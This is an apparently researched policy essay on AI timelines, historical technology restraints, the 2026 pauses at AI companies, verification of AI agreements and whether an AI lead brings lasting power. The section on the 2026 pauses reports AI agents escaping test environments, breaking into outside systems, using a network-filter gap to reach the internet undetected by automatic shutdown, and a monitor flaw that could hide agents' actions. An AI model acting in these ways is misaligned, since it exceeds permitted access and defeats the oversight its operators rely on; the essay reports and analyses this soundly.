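| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Select the runs of their own model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
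| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the judgment to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods give similar dates, but they share much of their evidence. Most depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's ratings of its own work, or its employees' impressions. An error in any of these would change several rows at once. At the low end of METR's range, where overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution would be a little over 1.2.

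The earliest date is the least convincing. When a model gives a measurement a probability below 4%, either the model or the measurement is wrong. Selecting the few runs that match assumes that the measurement is right and the model is otherwise sound. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model, but call that analysis highly preliminary. They also found that requiring the runs to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 moves the date later.

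They are right that speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity. If labour supplies a third of research effort, as in the calculation above, employees would need to become nearly five times as productive.

Other forecasters expect powerful AI decades later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events, in April and May 2026. The institute used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The gap between the forecasts is partly a gap between the events:

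| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | 2027 |
| OpenAI, as a target | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, by the institute's definition | Median of 2047 |
| Expert panel | AGI, by the institute's definition | Median of 2050 |

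The last two dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. Including the possibility that it doesn't would make their forecasts even later.

Differing definitions explain only part of the difference between the forecasts. A superhuman AI researcher needs only the narrow capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues describe, so someone could expect one in 2027 and the institute's AGI years later. But Lifland and colleagues also give roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is at least as hard to achieve as the institute's AGI. They expect automated research to extend quickly to other work. If the panel thinks this will take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion might suggest, it disagrees with Lifland and colleagues about what happens after research is automated.

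Timing explains some of the rest, since the panel answered half a year before METR's report. The institute itself has said that recent test results suggest the typical expert is underestimating progress. Answers also depend on who is asked. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025 and found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see models that others can't, but they also work among people who have bet their careers on rapid progress.

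The forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption could fail, given OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for such a slowdown, starting with an industry-wide pause and followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to control a superhuman AI researcher by the time they can build one.

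## Have rivals ever held back a powerful technology?

Vinge assumed that no slowdown in AI could survive competition. Several cases since 1970 allow a rough check of that assumption, with mixed results.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Berg had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The letter asked for a halt to such work and to experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. It had no legal force, but laboratories seem to have obeyed it.

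The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the halt with safety rules, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, issued its own guidelines in June 1976.

This halt was about as easy to achieve as any could be. Few laboratories had the skill, and most of them depended on public grants that they could lose. The people who asked for the halt were also the most likely to win the race, and they expected to return to work soon. Even so, the halt restrained only scientists who worked in the open. In the same years, the Soviet government was setting up a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons.

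### Editing the human germline

Germline editing changes an embryo's genes, and the child's descendants can inherit the changes. In December 2015, the organizers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

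One man, He Jiankui, broke the norm in secret with fairly ordinary equipment. Contrary to what Vinge's premise would predict, nobody rushed to follow him. A third edited child came from his own experiment, and nobody has confirmed another case since. This is partly because editing offered parents little, as doctors can already screen embryos for most serious inherited diseases. The restraint may weaken as the technique improves, and in 2025 American start-ups raised money to research embryo editing.

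The norm could recover from He's experiment because the harm was limited to three children. If a single unauthorized superintelligence could escape control, there might be no chance to restore a ban after one violation.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. By then, six countries had tested a bomb and Israel probably had one. There are nine nuclear powers today.

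The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, deserves some of the credit. Countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and agreed to inspections. The five that had already tested one kept theirs, in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. Inspectors knew what to look for because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either usually takes a large industrial plant.

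The treaty was one of several restraints on the spread of nuclear weapons. American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Some of the countries Kennedy had in mind might never have built one anyway. The treaty also failed to stop Iraq from running a secret programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

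The main problem with applying this precedent to AI is that the treaty held back the followers much more than the leaders. Between 1970 and the mid-1980s, the combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from about 38,000 warheads to more than 60,000.

A better precedent for two leading powers is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles, and from 1974 each side could have only one site, with up to 100 interceptors. Both could have built far more, yet the limit lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. American satellites could detect the large radars that such a system needs. In 1983 they detected an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet government later admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

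That is a counterexample to Vinge, since two rivals left a military technology mostly unbuilt for thirty years. But missile defences were expensive and fairly easy to overwhelm, so neither side gave up much. Each also knew the other would need years to build a national system.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, took effect in 1975 but did not provide for inspections.

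The Soviet government helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly inside a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions, but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

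Cheating was easy because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. In the 1990s, negotiators tried to add inspections. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it thought the inspections would miss cheating while exposing the secrets of honest companies. AI companies could object to inspections for the same reasons.

Still, the United States did not restart its own program in response to the Soviet violation, and the Soviet Union did not win the Cold War with its hidden weapons. Nixon could risk stopping alone because he had nuclear weapons. A government that expects superintelligence to overpower every other weapon has nothing to fall back on if it stops alone.

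### Where AI fits

| Technology | Military value | Visibility | Who could build it | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Possible, but unproven | High in open science | A few laboratories | Fair, through funders and publications |
| Germline editing | Little | Low until a birth | Many laboratories | Poor beforehand |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | High for plants and tests | Dozens of countries, given time | Good for declared plants |
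| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Low | Many countries | Poor |
| The most capable AI | Already high in hacking | High for data centres, low for what they run | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Fair for chips, poor for software |

Military value is the strongest reason to doubt that rivals will hold back AI, because armies would want a tool that can break into well-protected systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes a model that can find unknown security flaws in many such systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

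The best reason for hope is that so few builders make leading models. The hardware, like that for a bomb, is expensive, bulky and hard to make. But a data centre, like a vaccine factory, has both harmless and dangerous uses. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a more dangerous model. A finished model is also far easier to steal than a bomb, since a thief only has to copy a file.

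The four older cases show that competitors sometimes hold back, but they don't prove that leading AI powers would. The outcome depended on what each side thought it was giving up and whether it could catch the other cheating.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies provided newer evidence in 2026. In February, Anthropic removed its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is close to Vinge's reasoning.

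After AI agents broke out of test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic, both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed its slowdown to the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

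| What OpenAI stopped | When | What ended the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August | Smaller tests of the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs after agents tried to break out again |
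| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved by 28 September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of jobs stayed paused after the first stop until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss an alarm about a serious security breach within 30 minutes. The extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments when the largest run restarted.

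A month later, the new safeguards failed. An internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it found a gap in the network filters and used it to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Staff expected an automatic shutdown, but it never happened.

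OpenAI responded by pausing training for 11 days. It had teams of agents try to escape, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company alone decided when it was safe to continue. Three weeks after the restart, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed several other weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

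When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a product and not just training time. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But customers waited at most 47 days longer than planned for a new model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says the replacement was the first public OpenAI model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. Shelving one model therefore did not keep that kind of ability off the market for long.

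Anthropic's pauses were narrower, and the rest of its work continued. Its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

These episodes count against the strongest version of the argument from competition, that a company that stops even briefly can no longer compete. OpenAI stopped without any promise from its rivals and stayed near the front. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that its GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and trailed it by three points on another index.

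OpenAI's two training pauses are weak evidence that companies would give up a capability they could safely use. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop agents from attacking its computers. The pauses also did not seem to cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI said in November that its progress in pretraining had accelerated steeply in 2026.

The pauses also sacrificed little progress. If capability doubles every year, a company that stops for 11 days falls about 2% behind where it would have been. If capability doubled every month, the same pause would leave it more than 20% behind. Companies would therefore lose more ground by pausing during runaway growth, just when restraint became more urgent.

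A pause may not remove what made the model dangerous either. In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark relays Mowshowitz's suspicion that OpenAI resumed training the model behind the July attacks where it had left off instead of going back to an earlier version. Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, says he has no inside knowledge. He asked OpenAI to explain publicly what it did.

### The White House accord

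On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) and other coverage, each company would have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a committee of its board to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

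The accord might still help. Berg's letter had no legal force either, and outside auditors could eventually supply some of the information that companies need to trust each other. But Berg asked scientists to stop specific experiments, while a company could follow all of the accord's reported terms without stopping or slowing anything. Altman has since suggested using the accord's work on common standards to discuss limits.

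### The United States and China

Agreements among American companies would leave out China, the rival that American officials worry about most. Four days before the accord, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no date for opening the channel. The announcement also didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

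According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two governments.

Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says that exporters now need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless they are supplying a company based in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China had already threatened countermeasures.

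Bessent said the presidents agreed at that meeting that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI "under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, which neither Bessent's statement nor Xinhua's mentions.

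Bessent's version goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it limits only how armed forces use AI, and leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. It would also be very hard to check, because a single setting can be the only difference between a system that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't.

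Trump ruled out anything broader the same day, telling the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Xi sounded more willing to cooperate, though a country that is behind has more to gain from limits on the one ahead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two men expected to meet again in Miami in December.

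So far, the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached the same stage when they installed their hotline in 1963, but they took another nine years to limit missile defences, which would be a very long delay at the present pace of AI.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

An agreement to slow AI development would need something for inspectors to count, just as nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium. Chips are the obvious candidate. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Regulators could record each chip as it leaves the factory and check later where it is.

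That record would not include chips made in China or restricted chips smuggled across borders. Counting the Chinese-made chips would require inspectors in Chinese factories too. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips had reached China in the previous year. Such a wide range suggests that the records are poor.

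Large data centres are harder to hide. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 leading chips of the kind on sale in 2024 use about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can see the buildings and power lines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts ten ways of catching violations into three groups:

- Governments can use satellite images, energy use, customs records, financial intelligence and whistle-blowers without the other side's permission.
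- With permission, they can inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- If the chips themselves have suitable features, they can track where each chip is and have it report what it is doing.

Intelligence agencies already use the methods in the first group, and nuclear inspections provide a model for the second. The third is the least ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI by combining security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and information from staff. They add that many of these technologies don't exist yet or still need serious testing against people trying to defeat them.

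Rivals lack a way to learn what a chip has been doing without also learning the company's secrets. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would have to account for each fingerprint with records of a permitted training run.

If that worked, inspectors would need to check relatively few chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. A random sample of 300 chips would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of including none of the 10,000, so inspectors would catch the violation about 19 times out of 20. This sampling would not detect a run that used only unregistered chips.

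Better software makes an agreement to limit AI harder to verify every year. If software efficiency keeps roughly tripling annually, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four, few enough for a country to hide in an office building. Counting chips could therefore probably support an agreement for a few years, but a fixed limit on the size of data centres would gradually stop working.

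### Measuring the pace

For that reason, it would help to measure what companies' models can do as well as how many chips they have. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It is log-perplexity, which a company calculates by having a model predict a text it has not seen, one token at a time:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n

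Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI tests its models on some of its own computer code. Assuming that it uses natural logarithms, as in this formula, its scores translate into these typical probabilities for the correct token:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
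|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent internal model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit that none of them will pass until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. He suggests basing the limit on perplexity "and other measurements", but doesn't say what it should be. Reuters noted that he also didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

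Perplexity can miss enormous gains from later training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was vastly more capable. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress that came from reasoning models.

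Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. If one company divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a score of 0.76 becomes 0.84 even though the model predicts just as well. Measuring per character would solve that, but companies also train on different data. Rivals can still be scored on the same data. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026), Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's data, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

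Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki, want companies to report figures on automated research, and perplexity would be more useful alongside those figures. They found that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what to report. They also want independent auditors to receive the figures. Unless auditors can test the actual models, a company could report on an old model and keep its best one secret.

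Even good monitoring would not settle who stops first. *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper that Clark summarizes, models two companies whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Neither knows for certain whether the other is rational enough to stop. They race until the disaster happens if trust is low, almost certainly stop if it is high, and may do either if it is in between.

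Better monitoring can briefly make matters worse in that middle range. When each company can quickly see whether the other has stopped, it loses less by waiting for confirmation, so both may wait and neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still, because a rational rival will see it and follow almost at once. An inspection system that took months to report might therefore be too slow for AI, even if it eventually caught every cheat.

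## Would a lead in AI become lasting power over other countries?

Few governments would accept limits on AI, however well inspectors could check them, if they thought that finishing first would let them dominate everyone else. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a lead that large a decisive strategic advantage. Most arguments that AI could provide one follow the same steps:

1. One country has much more capable AI than any other.
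2. Its AI does scientific and engineering research, so the country gets ahead in most other technologies too.
3. Its factories turn the new designs into machines and weapons in large numbers.
4. Its armed forces can then defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom thought a machine might need a head start of only months to stop its competitors from catching up, according to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's blog summary of his chapter on the subject. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected vastly superhuman AI about a year after human-level AI and thought it would speed up every field of science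 and technology.

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition, perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead in technology, destroyed much of Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground campaign. If AI can do decades of research in a year or two, a lead of a year or two might give a country the same advantage.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. That is some reason to trust the start of the argument more than the end. The argument also needs every step to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each of the last three steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, a country with the best AI would have only about a 34% chance of reaching the last step.

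The leading country also has to control its own AI. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* says one country could gain the ability to disable its rivals' armed forces, including their nuclear weapons. A commenter objected that the post assumed this without showing it. The author replied that it would take both a large secret lead and AI that reliably obeyed its builders, and called that combination unlikely.

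### How a short delay becomes a large gap

If AI capability doubles every four months, a leader four months ahead of a follower has AI that is twice as capable. If automated research then makes the leader's progress ten times as fast, capability doubles every 12 days. The follower may still reach each level four months after the leader, but the leader's AI doubles ten times in those four months, which makes it 1,024 times as capable as the follower's.

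| Follower's delay | Leader's advantage at the normal pace | Leader's advantage at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1,024 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 5.7 times |
| 12 days | 1.07 times | 2 times |

If we measure capability by the length of task an AI system can complete, the follower's best system could do only a day's work while the leader's could do a four-year project.

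This gap is temporary. When the leader runs out of quick improvements, the follower is still surging, and four months later it is only one doubling behind again. If the surge lasts six months, the leader has the full thousandfold advantage for two months, and at least a 32-fold advantage for a little over six months in total. To gain lasting power, the leader must use that time to do something its rivals can't undo when they catch up.

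The four-month delay could also grow or shrink. A follower with fewer chips could fall further behind, while one that copied the leader's methods could skip some of the work. Nobody knows how fast AI progress could become, for the same reasons that estimates of a runaway are so uncertain.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that supremacy would depend on the size of the gap in capability, and that there is no threshold at which reaching superintelligence a week early would secure it. If China's AI stayed nearly as good as America's, China would probably remain a great power, regardless of who announced superintelligence first.

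### Copying, theft and published models

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain a decisive lead. By his account, many people doubt this because they expect AI to spread as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did. They think trade and theft would keep several projects close behind the leader, and that the others would form coalitions against it.

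The arithmetic partly supports his side. A British factory owner in 1800 lost little if a foreigner copied a machine a year after its invention, because machines didn't change much in a year. If progress becomes ten times faster, a rival has to copy ten times as quickly to keep the same relative position.

A lead is easiest to measure in published models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or eight points on its capabilities index. By Naam's rule of thumb, an eight-point lead would let the closed models handle tasks about three times as long. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the lag is also a rough guide to China's position. In April, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the index. Three days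 later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

The true lag may well be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't have seen, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months. Some of the difference could arise because companies that host open models for testers configure them badly, which lowers their scores. The lag also varies by subject. In hacking, it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. All these figures compare released models, so they leave out any that the leading companies keep for their own use.

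Even six months is a short time to be the only one with a weapon. Epoch AI had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 analyze the published code for some Firefox security fixes before Mozilla shipped them. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

A country could try to keep its lead by preventing others from copying its AI. In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong reader argues that spying will get much harder once AI systems replace human researchers, because no human employee would know the important secrets and foreign agents couldn't get jobs doing the research. With a head start of years, or possibly months, even a small country might then get far ahead of all others, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

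That may be right about spies, but rivals can also copy from what AI companies sell and announce. If a company sells access to its AI, a rival can train its own model on the answers. Tom Davidson points out that when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, the announcement and one chart made it much easier for others to build similar systems. A government could forbid both sales and announcements, but its companies would lose most of their income, and the country would lose much of the benefit of having the best AI.

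### Who has the chips

A thief who steals a model still needs chips to run it. If the leader has seven times as many chips, it can run seven copies of the model for each one the thief runs. The United States has roughly that lead over China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

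These shares are inexact because nobody records smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's total. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China, but doubts that smuggling supplies the millions of chips China would need to significantly close the gap.

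China can't yet make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's total output would provide less than 4% as much computing power. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's computing power could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if China smuggled in ten times as much memory as it makes, that figure would rise to only about 11%.

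Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, half of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the past nine months, and if a country could get no new chips, its share of the world's total would halve in nine months.

The American advantage in chips is large and, under the current export controls, likely to last for several years. But a race depends on how much computing power a single project can use, and American chips are divided among many companies and uses. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10%, and DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, barely 1%. It estimates that the United States has five times as much as China in total, yet puts China only three to six months behind. If China put most of its chips into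 one project, it could catch up or even lead, but every other Chinese company would have to give up its chips.

The United States is vulnerable too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 American data centres, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but nearly all the leading chips inside them come from TSMC in Taiwan. A war over Taiwan would cut off new supplies to both the United States and China. China might suffer more overall, since Epoch AI estimates that its economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor supply shock, but the United States would lose the growth that its lead in AI depends on.

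### From designs to factories

Even if nobody could copy the leading country's AI, that country would still have to use it to develop other technology. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect this to happen quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI that can speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons such as drone swarms.

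Much of that research would have to happen outside a computer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because scientists need time to run experiments, arrange supplies of specialized materials and comply with regulations. AI could help a great deal by ruling out many bad designs before they are tested, but a new jet engine would still have to run on a test stand, and a new alloy would still have to spend months under load before anyone knew how it wears.

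Chip production is a good test of how fast a rich industry can grow when its customers will pay almost anything. In May 2026, CNAS called the supply of AI chips a binding constraint on new computing capacity, because new factories take years to build. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that much faster growth would require dramatic changes in the economy. The leading companies can expand for a while by taking a larger share of existing capacity, but after that their growth depends on how quickly the whole industry builds.

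Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit data centres more than money would, though he thought American natural gas could supply it. China is behind in AI but generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Its factories also installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably turn designs into physical goods sooner. An American lead in AI would have to be large enough to make up for that, or the United States would need its allies' factories as well as its own.

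### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might come to dominate without threatening anybody, simply by growing faster. Take a country with 25% of world output that grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. After ten years, its output is 13.8 times as large and the rest of the world's is 1.34 times as large. Its share is:

25 × 13.8 / (25 × 13.8 + 75 × 1.34) = 77%

It passes half of world output in a little under five years. For comparison, China's growth of around 10% a year for three decades was among the fastest of any large economy.

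The result depends on everyone else staying at 3% for ten years. Suppose they copy the leader's technology after some delay and then grow at 30% too. The leader's share stops rising on the day they catch its growth rate:

| Years before the others also grow at 30% | Leader's final share of world output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 52% |
| More than 10 | At least 77% |

With steady growth, then, a lead of a few months matters very little. The leading country would have to keep its technology from spreading for almost five years to reach half of world output, and published AI models have been catching up with the leading ones within a year.

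Davidson's argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) needs growth that keeps speeding up. If AI and robots can do all the work, output can buy more workers, who produce more output, so a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms. He uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y is output, Y₀ is output at the start, k sets the pace of growth and t is time. This is the p = 2 pattern again, and a larger economy reaches infinity sooner. Suppose two blocs don't trade with each other, and one has 60% of world output and the other 40%. If the larger bloc would reach infinity after 20 years, the smaller would take 30. The larger bloc would have 75% of world output after 15 years and 92% after 19. Physical limits would stop the growth before infinity, but they might not stop it before one bloc's economy had become far larger than the other's.

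Countries that trade freely grow as a single economy, so a country with 25% of world output can't outgrow the other 75% if they have the same AI and trade with one another. It needs to start with more than half. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of the world's total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

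A country doesn't need most of the world economy to be extremely powerful. Britain ruled a huge empire even though, by the usual estimates, it never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output. But its head start didn't keep Germany and the United States from catching up.

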